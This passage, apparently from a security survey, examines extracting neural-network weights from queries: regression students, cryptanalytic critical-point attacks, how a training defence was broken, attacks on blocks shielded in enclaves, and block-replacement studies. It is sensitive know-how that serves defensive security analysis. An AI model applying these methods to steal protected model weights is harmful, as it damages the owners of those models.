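They tested the method on 150 synthetic teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons, using 30,000 random inputs for each, or at least 100 pairs per weight. With students four times as wide as the teachers, the method recovered 118 teachers. Of the recovered networks, 111 had the right number of neurons and the other seven had up to four extra.

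Teachers with at least as many neurons as inputs were the hardest to recover. For one with eight neurons and two inputs, the students' errors were still falling slowly after more than a day of training. This suggests that some of the 32 failed runs were slow rather than permanently stuck.

Teachers trained on real images were larger but not necessarily harder to recover. They had one hidden layer of 64 to 256 neurons and had learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). The attacker needed the scores for all classes, not just the label. The researchers compared weights by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For the largest digit teacher, which had 256 neurons, the method returned 258, with an average cosine distance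 of 0.0002 from the originals. For a GELU teacher with 64 neurons, it returned 69 that were equally accurate.

The abstract reports under 10% surplus neurons, but several results exceed that. For a ReLU teacher with 64 neurons, the recovered network had about 72 when the teacher was trained on digits and about 123 when it was trained on CIFAR-10. Extra neurons do little harm to a working copy. A low average distance can hide a missed neuron. In one softplus experiment, the average distance was 0.011 and the largest was 0.68, so one missed neuron out of 64 accounts for the whole average.

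The deepest trained teacher had three hidden layers of 30 neurons and classified digits. The method used 50 students per stage, each three times as wide as the teacher, and found the right number of neurons in every layer except the last, which had four too many. The recovered network's error was about a thousand times lower than that of similar-sized networks trained directly. The researchers also tried a small image network with two convolutional layers of 16 channels, treating each channel's kernel as one neuron's weight vector. They call the results good but preliminary.

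Input directions that never vary caused problems here, as they do with linear layers. Corner pixels are almost always the same across digit images, so the students' weights for those pixels stayed at their random starting values. The researchers had to leave those pixels out when grouping the neurons.

### Natural images against designed noise

*Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that recovery failed when the teacher grew to 512 neurons. This teacher, trained on MNIST, had 407,050 weights and biases. The recovery attempt used Expand-and-Cluster with 30 students of 2,048 neurons each and the 60,000 training digits as inputs.

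The students fitted these pairs with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but the method found only about 82 neurons, and their average cosine distance from the teacher's was 0.715. That is an angle of about 73°, so the recovered weights were nearly useless. On clothing images, the students' error was about 5, 50,000 times higher than on the digits.

The team then changed the inputs by rotating and flipping the digits and by adding random noise to every pixel, either centred on zero or biased in one direction. For biased noise, they made one copy of each image with a random number between 0 and 1 added to each pixel, and another with a number between −1 and 0. They also built grid images from nine patches of different digits.

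| Inputs | Pairs | Neurons found | Average distance | Largest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 60,000 | 16% | 0.715 | 0.90 |
| Digits and rotated digits | 180,000 | 104% | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| Digits and flipped digits | 180,000 | 102% | 0.020 | 0.87 |
| Digits, noise centred on zero | 180,000 | 41% | 0.504 | 0.89 |
| Grid images | 180,000 | 108% | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| Digits, biased noise | 180,000 | 100% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
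| Grid images, biased noise | 180,000 | 100% | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Beiser and colleagues explain the results by how much each input changes the neurons' weighted sums. A neuron's weights can be recovered only if its sum moves across the curved part of the activation function. Independent noise centred on zero mostly cancels out when a neuron sums 784 pixels. If all of a neuron's weights were 0.1, such noise would typically change its sum by about 1.6, whereas biased noise between 0 and 1 would change it by about 39. Noise on every pixel also makes the constant pixels vary. Too large a change also hinders recovery, because it pushes the sum onto the flat or straight part of the function. Halving the range of the biased noise raised the average distance to 0.358, and doubling it gave a distance of 0.015.

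The paper concludes that standard changes such as rotation bring "little to no improvement", which is too harsh if the attacker doesn't need every neuron. An average of 0.018 with a largest value of 0.87 would fit a copy that recovered all but about ten of the 512 neurons almost exactly.

Recovery failed on natural images even though 60,000 digits, with ten output numbers each, give 600,000 equations for 407,050 unknowns. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the students overfitted because there were too few pairs. Each student had about 1.6 million weights and biases, so it could match the outputs in many ways.

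They also ran tests in which both the teacher's training and the attack started from only 5,000 digits. Without added inputs, they recovered teachers of up to 32 neurons, which have 25,450 weights and biases. The digits gave 50,000 equations, fewer than the 50,890 weights and biases of a 64-neuron teacher. Biased noise extended the range to 256 neurons, and combining it with grid images extended it to 512. They describe this as recovering networks with up to 100 times more parameters than training images. The ratio for the 512-neuron teacher is 81, and the attack used 180,000 inputs made from the 5,000 digits.

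### Why the noisy images count as chosen inputs

A noisy copy of a recorded input, like the negated copies discussed earlier, helps only if the attacker can run the block on it. The successful experiments therefore depend on chosen inputs. The experiment closest to the situation of an attacker who only records ordinary use is the one with 60,000 natural digits, which failed.

The comparison does not show whether more natural images would have worked, because the noisy set was both different in kind and three times as large. The rotated and flipped sets were as large as the noisy set and came close, but they were also altered copies of the same digits. A device's owner could run many thousands of different photographs or texts through a model, and none of these studies tested recovery from such a collection. Two teachers are too few to establish a rule, but natural images were enough for the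 256-neuron teacher, which had about three equations per weight or bias, and not for the 512-neuron teacher, which had about 1.5.

A passive attacker would also have trouble noticing the failure. Beiser and colleagues found that training error is a poor guide and recommend testing the student on a different kind of data, in their case clothing images. A passive attacker cannot choose inputs, so they can only test the student on recorded pairs held back from training. That test is enough if the copy is meant only for ordinary use.

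### How far these networks are from a deployed block

GPT-2's feed-forward block has six times as many neurons and about twelve times as many weights as the largest teacher recovered here. A block of the same shape with 4,096 inputs would have about 134 million weights. The number of hidden neurons per input also matters. GPT-2's block has four, a ratio that only the hardest synthetic teachers reached, while the 512-neuron teacher had about 0.65. But GPT-2's block returns 768 numbers per pair, compared with 10 from the image classifiers and one from most of the synthetic teachers. The extra outputs should help the attacker, as in the learning guarantees described earlier, but none of these experiments varied the number of outputs.

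The largest attempt, with 1,024 neurons, failed because the computers ran out of memory. The grouping step is a likely cause, because it compares every neuron of every student with every other. Thirty students of 4,096 neurons require about 7.5 billion comparisons, and the same procedure for GPT-2's block would require about 68 billion. An attacker who wants a working copy rather than the original weights can skip the grouping and use a single wide student with a low enough error as the replacement block.

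Deeper networks take more work per neuron to recover. The three-layer digit network had only about 25,600 weights, yet each recovered layer required a new set of 50 student networks. None of the recovered networks included attention, layer normalization or skip connections. Martinelli and colleagues say that recovering modern convolutional networks will first require analyzing the symmetries that skip connections introduce.

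The effect of the activation function varies with network size. Of the random teachers with two inputs and two neurons, Sandbrink and colleagues' students copied 99% with tanh, 77% with softplus and 67% with ReLU. With eight neurons, they copied 27% with ReLU, 23% with tanh and 9% with softplus. These students had the same width as their teachers, and extra width might change the order again. Martinelli and colleagues recovered a GELU network at only one size, 64 neurons, so there has been little testing of the activation function GPT-2 uses.

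Small convolutional blocks are much closer in size to the networks that researchers have recovered. Two 3×3 convolutions with 64 channels and a ReLU between them have 73,728 weights, less than a fifth as many as the 512-neuron teacher. A single 32×32 activation would supply up to 1,024 patch pairs, each with 64 output numbers.

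## Extraction with chosen inputs: finding where ReLU neurons switch

A student network trained by gradient descent often gets stuck before it finds the teacher's neurons. An attacker who can feed any vector into a ReLU block can recover its neurons more directly, by finding inputs at which a neuron switches on or off and working out that neuron's weights from how the output changes there. Researchers developed this method for complete networks, where the attacker chooses the network's input and reads its raw output scores, but much of it carries over to a shielded block.

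### What the output does where a neuron switches

A ReLU network of any depth is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into flat-sided regions, and no neuron switches inside a region, so the network acts there as a single linear layer with a constant slope. An input on the border between two regions, where one neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, is a critical point of that neuron.

Take a block with two inputs and one neuron:

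y = 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1)

The attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and queries the block around x₁ = −4 and x₁ = 4. The output is 0 with slope 0 at x₁ = −4, and 15 with slope 3 at x₁ = 4. If the neuron switches only once between these points, the two straight lines meet at the switching point, and 15 + 3(x₁ − 4) = 0 gives x₁ = −1. The attacker queries (−1, 0) and gets 0, as predicted. In a larger network, a different output would mean that several neurons switch in the interval, and the attacker would split it in half and repeat the test on each half.

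Next, the attacker measures the slopes around (−1, 0) with small steps. Where the neuron is on, the output rises by 3 per unit of x₁ and falls by 6 per unit of x₂. Where it is off, both slopes are 0. The difference, (3, −6), is the outgoing weight times the incoming weights (1, −2). The attacker can't tell how this product splits between the outgoing and incoming weights, but any split gives the same function. If the incoming weights are (1, −2), the bias must be 1 for the weighted sum to be zero at (−1, 0).

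Other neurons don't disturb this calculation if none of them switches nearby, because their slopes are the same on both sides and cancel in the difference. But they make it unclear which side is active. Suppose the other neurons add 10x₁ + 10x₂ near the critical point. The attacker then measures slopes of (10, 10) on one side and (13, 4) on the other. A neuron with weights (1, −2) and a background slope of (10, 10) would produce these slopes, but so would a neuron with weights (−1, 2), active on the opposite side, and a background slope of (13, 4).

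### Signatures and signs

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov built a general attack on this idea. Neural networks resemble ciphers in that both alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones, so they borrowed from differential cryptanalysis, which breaks ciphers by comparing the outputs for inputs that differ in a chosen way. Their attack has two stages for each layer. Signature recovery finds each neuron's weights up to an unknown factor, and sign recovery decides whether that factor is positive or negative. The attacker can then calculate the layer's outputs for any input and attack the next layer in the same way.

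To find the signatures of the first hidden layer, the attacker collects critical points along many random lines through the input space. All critical points of a given first-layer neuron give the same signature. A deeper neuron's border bends wherever an earlier neuron switches, so its critical points usually give different signatures. The attacker therefore keeps only the signatures that repeat.

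In deeper layers, the attacker can no longer change one input of the layer at a time. They move the network's input in many random directions, use the layers already recovered to calculate how the target layer's input changes, and solve linear equations for the weights. If a neuron in the previous layer is off at a critical point, the attacker can't recover the weight on its output from that point. One critical point might give (a, b, 0, d, 0) and another (a, b, 0, 0, e), each multiplied by its own unknown factor. Since the ratio of a to b matches, the attacker rescales and merges them into (a, b, 0, d, e), then looks for another critical point to fill in the third weight.

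*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the EUROCRYPT 2026 cryptography conference, reports that the 2020 attack extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 weights and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons in less than an hour. The attack used 2^21.5 queries (about 3 million), or 30 per weight. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026), the 2020 attack was 2^20 (about a million) times as accurate as the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues and used 100 times fewer queries.

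### Faster ways to find the signs

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov could find signs quickly only when each layer was much narrower than the one before. Otherwise they tried every combination of signs in the layer. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, while 256 neurons have about 10⁷⁷. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues replaced this search with polynomial-time methods in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023).

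The simplest way to recover the neurons' signs works when the attacker can move the layer's input in as many independent directions as the layer has neurons. For each small move, the attacker calculates how much every neuron's weighted sum changes, apart from the sign, and measures how much the output changes. Solving the resulting linear equations gives each neuron's influence on the output. An off neuron has zero influence, so the attacker can tell which neurons are on or off at that input, which determines each neuron's sign. For a layer of 256 neurons, the method took 257 queries and about 16 seconds.

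The attacker has less control over deeper layers because neurons that are off block some changes to the input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. On average, an attacker could move the first layer's output in 127 independent directions, the second's in 80, and those of the fourth and later layers in only 68.

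For these layers they invented the neuron wiggle, a test for a neuron's sign. Starting at one of the neuron's critical points, the attacker moves the input in the direction that changes the neuron's weighted sum most, then in the opposite direction. Only one of the two moves turns the neuron on, and that move usually changes the output more. Changes in other neurons can make the test give the wrong sign, so the attacker repeats it at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote. The vote was 199 to 1 for one neuron in the seventh layer, but 105 to 95 in favour of the wrong sign for another.

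Used alone on every layer, the wiggle found 2,038 of the 2,048 signs, and the votes were close for all ten mistakes. For the last hidden layer, Canales-Martínez and colleagues also have a faster method that relies on this layer's outgoing weights being the same for every input. They estimated their total of about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer from the average time per neuron, which was 234 seconds for the wiggle. The five layers that need the wiggle would take about 83 hours if their neurons were tested one at a time.

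### Eight layers of 256 neurons, or three layers?

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested only the sign stage on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.25 million weights and biases, assuming that the attacker already had the correct signatures. Their result is therefore consistent with Liu and colleagues' statement that nobody before them could efficiently recover parameters beyond the third hidden layer. Liu and colleagues report that Foerster and others later ran both stages on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, and failed to recover the fourth layer in over 36 hours because of the signature stage.

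| Attack | Hidden layers | Stages tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 of 128 neurons | Both | Recovered |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 of 256 neurons | Signs only | Nearly all signs with the wiggle alone |
| Foerster and others | 8 of 16 neurons | Both | Stopped after layer 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8 neurons | Both | Almost all weights |

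Liu and colleagues found that depth breaks signature recovery partly because the equations for a neuron's weights often have no unique solution. Suppose five neurons are on in layer 3 but only three are on in layer 2. Small changes to the input can then move the outputs of layer 3 in only three independent directions, too few to solve for five weights of a neuron in layer 4. The chance of such a bottleneck rises with every layer. If each earlier layer had a 60% chance of having enough active neurons, three layers would all have enough 22% of the time, and seven layers would only 3% of the time. On a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4 gave a unique solution. By combining the incomplete solutions from pairs of critical points at which different earlier neurons are on, Liu and colleagues could use at least 90% of the points.

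The other problem comes from neurons deeper than the target layer. Two critical points of a neuron in layer 6 can give matching signatures for layer 4 if the same neurons in layers 4 and 5 are on at both points. The 2020 attack would accept such a match as a neuron of layer 4. To remove these false neurons, Liu and colleagues use the layers already recovered to calculate where the neuron's border should run, then query the real network there. If the border isn't there, a neuron they haven't yet recovered must have bent it, so the critical point belongs to a deeper layer.

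With these repairs they extracted networks from start to finish, each with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons, trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. The copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. On other inputs, the output can depend on weights that the attack missed. The CIFAR-10 network has about 25,100 weights and biases, and all but about 500 are in the first hidden layer, which is the easiest to recover. None of these experiments extracted the network with eight layers of 256 neurons from start to finish.

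### How cost and rounding grow with the network

The wiggle uses 200 critical points per neuron and three queries at each, so a layer of 256 neurons takes 153,600 queries, plus those needed to find the critical points. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect it to work better in wider layers, because weight vectors in high dimensions are closer to perpendicular and a move aimed at one neuron disturbs the others less. They say its running time grows with roughly the cube of the input size, but the times they measured rose much more slowly, from 37 seconds per neuron with 256 inputs to 114 seconds with 3,072.

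Width also makes false signatures rarer, since two critical points of a deep neuron are less likely to share the same active neurons in between. Liu and colleagues attacked layer 4 of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, using 100,000 critical points. They obtained 189 groups of matching signatures, only three of them from deeper layers, but at least 70 of the layer's 256 neurons were still missing. Finding more critical points takes proportionally more queries, but combining them in pairs takes much more computing time as the collection grows. Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, criticise calculating signatures for a huge number of candidate points and grouping them afterwards, and propose an attack without the grouping step.

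Small errors also accumulate with depth, because the attacker uses the recovered weights of one layer to solve for the next. These attacks assume the network uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is about 500 million times more precise than 32-bit. Even so, Liu and colleagues had to rescale their equations to keep errors down. In the third layer of one network, the rescaling made the partial weights about ten times more precise and raised the share of critical points they could match from 88.9% to 96.2%.

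### Unknown architectures and smooth activation functions

Nearly all these attacks require the attacker to know the number of layers and neurons. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover these numbers during the attack. They guess a layer's width, starting at one neuron, and raise the guess until the results fit. If the layer has eight neurons and the attacker guesses ten, the list of recovered neurons contains two that don't exist. When the attacker solves for the next layer, the weights attached to those two come out as zero, which shows that the guess was two too high. They recognise the last hidden layer by its outgoing weights, which never vary with the input, the same property that the sign method for that layer uses. They ran complete attacks on networks with and without widening layers. *Extracting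 CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks.

Designers of enclave systems usually assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, so for a shielded block the activation function matters more. Smooth functions such as GELU have no sharp bend and therefore no critical points, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues excluded them from their attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extends extraction to GELU, SiLU, SELU, the sigmoid and others, and recovers both weights and biases, so designers can no longer count on GELU to stop this kind of attack. Hiding the output scores may not be enough either, since *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab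 and colleagues) uses only the predicted label.

### A defence in training, and its defeat

Kurian and Aysu proposed a defence, TraintoDefend, that adds a training penalty to push chosen pairs of neurons towards similar weights. They reasoned that similar neurons would switch at nearly the same inputs, so the change in slope would mix their weights and the attacker couldn't separate them. Since extraction proceeds layer by layer, protecting the first layer could be enough. They reported that existing attacks did not succeed within 48 hours.

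Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the attacks had instead failed when the software grouped the signatures. Similar neurons still switch at separate inputs, and an attacker who takes small enough steps can tell these inputs apart and measure each neuron's signature. But the grouping rule matched two signatures if enough of their coordinates agreed, even if the rest were far apart. If three agreeing coordinates were enough, for example, the rule would merge neurons with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9).

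Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that fits a single scale factor to all the coordinates and checks how well the whole vector, including the bias, matches. The share of first-layer signatures recovered rose from 0% to 100% on six networks that classify digits, with a relative error of at most 2 parts in 10 million. The experiment covered only the protected layer, but the defence relied entirely on that layer. They also describe a study by Noman and others of a defence that rounds the outputs. Rounding hides the tiny differences that the original attack measures, but Noman and others still recovered models by taking longer steps.

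### Guarantees for attackers who choose inputs

Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is heuristic and not guaranteed to work in unlucky cases, such as when a neuron almost never switches. Some other results come with proofs, but they cover shallower networks. According to Shen and colleagues, Daniely and Granot showed that an attacker can recover a functionally equivalent copy of any ReLU network with one hidden layer, without knowing its width. The title of Daniely and Granot's paper, *An exact poly-time membership-queries algorithm for extraction a three-layer ReLU network*, suggests a further result for two hidden layers. (A membership query is a chosen input.) So for one hidden layer, the hard cases that defeat learners who see only random examples don't protect the network from an attacker who can choose inputs.

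Fornasier and colleagues prove a guarantee for smooth activation functions and hidden layers wider than the input. Their network has one output and adds up its neurons with equal weight:

f(x) = g(w₁·x + b₁) + … + g(wₘ·x + bₘ)

The attacker estimates the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slope changes gradually, instead of looking for a sudden change in slope. At any input, this matrix is a weighted sum of w₁w₁ᵀ, …, wₘwₘᵀ. Only the weighting varies from input to input, so the attacker can find the space that these m terms span by estimating the matrix at enough inputs. The attacker then searches that space for matrices of the form wwᵀ, which give the weights up to sign. Further derivatives along the recovered weight vectors give the signs and rough biases, and gradient descent refines the biases.

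With D inputs and m neurons, the method needs on the order of D·m²·log²m queries, and the proof covers widths up to roughly D² divided by a logarithmic factor. It assumes noiseless outputs and random incoming weights. For 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the formula gives about 470 billion queries if the unknown constant is 1. The required precision is an even bigger obstacle. With the constants again set to 1, the error in the estimated derivatives would have to stay below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can't achieve for second derivatives. The theorem also excludes GELU, because it requires the activation function's second derivative to rise or fall steadily around zero, and GELU's second derivative peaks at zero. In experiments, recovery remained accurate and efficient up to about D²/2 neurons, so the theorem's conditions are probably stricter than an attacker would need.

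### The method at an enclave boundary

An attacker who can write into the shielded block's input only has to recover the layers inside the block, however deep the rest of the model is. If the enclave holds the ninth and tenth of twelve layers, the attacker has two layers to recover, a depth that the 2020 attack could handle. Adding layers to the enclave makes the attack harder.

The attacker also sees a whole output vector, while much of the published work uses a single output number. Abad and colleagues study what the extra numbers add. Give the example neuron a second output with outgoing weight −1, so that the block returns 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) and −ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1). The slopes on the two sides of a critical point now differ by a matrix:

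(3, −6)
(−1, 2)

Every row is a multiple of the incoming weights (1, −2), and every column is a multiple of the outgoing weights (3, −1). With one hidden layer, a single critical point therefore gives all the weights of one neuron, up to scale and sign. In deeper blocks, the columns give the outgoing weights directly only for the last hidden layer.

For a block with one hidden layer, an attacker who only wants a working copy can skip the sign stage, because reversing a neuron's sign changes the output only by a linear term (see the section on identifiability). The attacker can pick all the signs arbitrarily and add a linear layer alongside the hidden one to correct the errors, fitting it by least squares to recorded input-output pairs. For a block with 768 inputs, the fit needs at least 769 independent pairs.

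Consider a feed-forward block the size of GPT-2's, but with ReLU in place of GELU. Each of its 3,072 neurons switches on or off at a hyperplane, so a long enough line through the input space would cross nearly all of these hyperplanes. The line passes through up to 3,073 regions, and measuring the slope matrix takes 769 queries in each. The total is about 2.4 million queries, or one for every two weights, plus the queries that locate the borders. This attack would be easy in exact arithmetic.

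Rounding makes extraction much harder. Suppose the 3,072 borders lie about 0.003 apart along the line, so the attacker can take steps of 0.001 without crossing one. If the outputs are around 1, each carries a rounding error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, and the measured slopes are off by up to about 0.0001. In 16-bit arithmetic (fp16), the slopes could be off by about 1, which may be as large as the slopes themselves. Longer steps would reduce the error but would cross several borders at once. A wide block running in 16-bit arithmetic is therefore partly protected by accident, although Noman and others' success against rounded outputs suggests that a designer shouldn't rely on this.

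The output vector helps here as well, because all the rows of the slope difference should point in the same direction. Abad and colleagues calculate the single direction that fits them best. If 768 outputs respond about equally strongly and their rounding errors are independent, this should reduce the error by a factor of about 28 compared with using one output. In tests at 64, 32 and 16 bits, they recovered weights more accurately than with a single output, especially at 32 bits. They also tried longer steps and additional measurements, but these could make the result worse at low precision, because the attacker could no longer tell reliably whether two inputs lay in the same region. Even rough weights could be useful as the starting point for a student trained by regression, though none of these studies tested that combination.

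The attack is weaker if the attacker can choose only the model's own input. When the layers before the block run outside the enclave with readable weights, the attacker is in the same position as someone who has already recovered those layers. They can calculate the block's input for any image, but can move it in only some directions, such as 68 out of 256 in the CIFAR-10 network. An app that accepts only ordinary 8-bit images also limits each pixel to steps of 1/255 of its range, which may be too coarse to stay inside one region. Text is harder still because words can't change by tiny amounts. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list both text inputs and transformers as open problems. Writing a vector directly into the block's input avoids the text problem, since activations can change by tiny amounts.

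### Can passive pairs replace chosen ones?

In a block with 768 input dimensions, measuring one slope matrix takes 769 input vectors from the same region, where every neuron keeps the same on/off state. An attacker who only records ordinary use cannot choose the inputs. With 3,072 hidden neurons, there are so many possible on/off patterns that two different tokens will hardly ever share one, so the recordings would contain almost no groups from which to measure a slope.

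Recovery is less hopeless when the hidden layer is narrow. Ten neurons have at most 1,024 on/off patterns, so about 790,000 input-output pairs, or 1,600 texts of 500 tokens, would provide 769 pairs per pattern if the inputs were spread evenly. But the attacker would still have to work out which pairs share a pattern. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's proof that even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits a fixed set of pairs is NP-complete. Attackers who choose their own inputs are unlikely to face this difficulty.

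Repeated runs of the same prompt might give an attacker some of what chosen inputs would. Li, Wang and colleagues used the small random differences between such runs to solve for linear layers. On a system with similar variation, many runs of one prompt could give the slope of a ReLU block in one region. A second prompt would give the slope in another region, but hundreds of neurons might have switched between the two, and the difference between the slopes would mix all their weights. To isolate one neuron, the attacker needs two regions that share a border, and ordinary prompts will supply such a pair only by luck.

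An attacker can still use recorded pairs to check and refine weights found with chosen inputs, and to identify neurons that never switch in ordinary use and so don't need separate recovery. An attacker with only recorded pairs has to use regression. In the previous section, regression on natural images did not recover the weights of the digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons.

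## Experience with replacing blocks inside large trained networks

In the student-network experiments described earlier, the largest teacher whose weights anyone recovered had 512 hidden neurons. Engineers and interpretability researchers routinely fit substitutes for much larger blocks, using the same regression an attacker would. They only need the substitute to work, so they don't try to recover the original weights. They also have the whole model and as much data as they like, so their results show what regression can do under good conditions.

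### Retraining blocks from random weights

Chandrasegaran, Poli and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to an attacker's task, as a control in *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting*. Grafting means editing a trained model by replacing parts of it. In the control, which they call self-grafting, they replaced a block with one of the same design but random weights, then trained the new block to reproduce the original's outputs. Their main test model, DiT-XL/2, is a diffusion transformer, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. It has 28 layers, each with an attention block of 5.3 million weights and a feed-forward block of 10.6 million. The feed-forward block has 1,152 inputs and outputs and 4,608 hidden neurons.

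Training each block took about 8,000 images and less than 30 minutes on a single H100. At 256 tokens per image, a feed-forward block gets about 2 million input-output pairs, or some 220 output numbers per weight. The 512-neuron digit classifier that students failed to recover from natural images had only about 1.5 output numbers per weight.

They judged the results by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better. The original model scores 2.27, and a smaller 24-layer model of the same family scores 3.73.

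| Blocks replaced | Random weights | After regression | After fine-tuning the whole model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 attention | 76.27 | 2.51 | Not needed |
| 5 feed-forward | 297.34 | 2.33 | Not needed |
| 28 attention | 289.23 | 16.78 | 2.49 |
| 28 feed-forward | 314.72 | Not reported | 2.54 |

With five layers replaced (the 1st, 8th, 17th, 27th and 28th), regression alone restored almost all of the model's original quality. These results matter most here because an enclave often holds no more than a few layers. Nobody checked whether the new weights resemble the old ones.

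For attention, the absolute error (L1) gave a better FID than the squared error (L2), 2.51 against 2.58. For feed-forward blocks, L2 did better, with 2.33 against 2.83 for L1. Chandrasegaran and colleagues point to a few very large activations, especially in deep layers, which dominate a squared error. But the feed-forward activations varied even more than the attention ones, so outliers can't fully explain the results. The team suggests that the feed-forward blocks' extra weights make them less sensitive to outliers. An attacker could choose the loss function without knowing the explanation, because the error on held-out pairs favoured the same loss functions.

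The exact position of the block's boundary also matters. DiT-XL/2 multiplies each attention block's output by a learned factor before adding it to the running activation. When the team regressed on this scaled output, the L2 result worsened from 2.58 to 3.00, while the L1 result stayed at 2.51. If an enclave released only the scaled output, an attacker using squared error might get a worse copy just because of the scale of the numbers.

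A substitute feed-forward block doesn't need to be the same width as the original. The team replaced all 28 feed-forward blocks with narrower ones of 3,456 neurons and got an FID of 2.66 after fine-tuning. Wider blocks of 6,912 neurons reached 2.42, slightly better than blocks of the original size.

### Compressing a language model block by block

Companies also replace blocks to make a model cheaper to run. In *Puzzle*, an NVIDIA project, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer language model. For every layer they built a library of substitutes that need less computation, including attention blocks with fewer key and value heads, feed-forward blocks with 10% to 87% of the original's neurons, and single linear layers. A search program then picked one option per layer, which could include dropping a block, to meet a speed and memory target. The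 resulting model, Nemotron-51B, runs up to 2.17 times as fast as the original.

Bercovich and colleagues trained each substitute on the original layer's recorded inputs and outputs, using about a billion tokens. The loss was the squared error divided by the sum of the squared outputs. They usually trained a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks separately. When training a new attention block, they fed its output into the original, frozen feed-forward block and compared the outputs of the complete layers. The loss therefore penalised attention errors according to their effect on the layer's output. An attacker could use the same method wherever the next block runs outside the enclave.

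They tested the assembled model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 81.66 | 8.93 |
| Nemotron-51B after block-wise regression only | 78.39 | 8.67 |
| Nemotron-51B after distilling the whole model on 45 billion tokens | 80.20 | 8.99 |

Regression contributed less than the middle row suggests. When the team restricted the search to deleting blocks, with no regression, the model still scored 75.40 on MMLU. Large models tolerate missing parts, so a high benchmark score doesn't prove that the substitutes copied the originals well. The substitutes also started from the original's weights. A narrower feed-forward block, for example, kept the neurons that contributed most to the output. An attacker can only do something similar if the shielded block comes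 from a public model.

Increasing the data from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1 billion tokens per block raised the assembled models' MMLU scores only slightly, from 78.27 to 78.44 and 78.54. MT-Bench rose from 8.51 to 8.98, but the team reports scores of 8.61 and 8.67 for other models that also used a billion tokens, so part of that rise may be noise.

The losses were larger when Bercovich and colleagues repeated the procedure using only books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly literary works. MMLU fell from 78.39 to 74.84, and the score on its science and mathematics questions fell from 70.35 to 64.5. An attacker who recorded input-output pairs from only one kind of text would probably see similar losses on other kinds, and perhaps larger ones without the original weights as a starting point.

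NVIDIA has since applied the method to other models. A version of Llama-3.1-405B kept 99.5% of the original's average benchmark score. A simplified variant of the method, miniPuzzle, gives every layer the same design. It cut a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion parameters and kept 99.94% of the score.

### Sparse substitutes for feed-forward blocks

Interpretability researchers replace feed-forward blocks because they want a version whose neurons people can understand. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders, which are networks with one very wide hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A transcoder TC learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block F by minimizing

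‖F(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the transcoder's hidden activations)

The λ term pushes most hidden neurons to zero on any given token, which makes the rest easier to interpret. A larger λ gives a simpler but less accurate copy.

Researchers trained transcoders, which imitate a block's computation, for GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They put the transcoders into each model one at a time, without fine-tuning, and measured the change in the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens. The baseline was a block that always returned its average output. Transcoders matched or beat sparse autoencoders, an older tool that reconstructs a block's activations, though the researchers acknowledge that errors in the copy may lose important information. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A transcoder in the eleventh feed-forward block recovered most,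 but not all, of the model's performance with a handful of neurons.

Later transcoders are larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 hidden neurons per layer for the Qwen-3 language models, and notes that such transcoders train on up to billions of tokens. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator, FLUX.1, with transcoders that also depend on the current denoising step.

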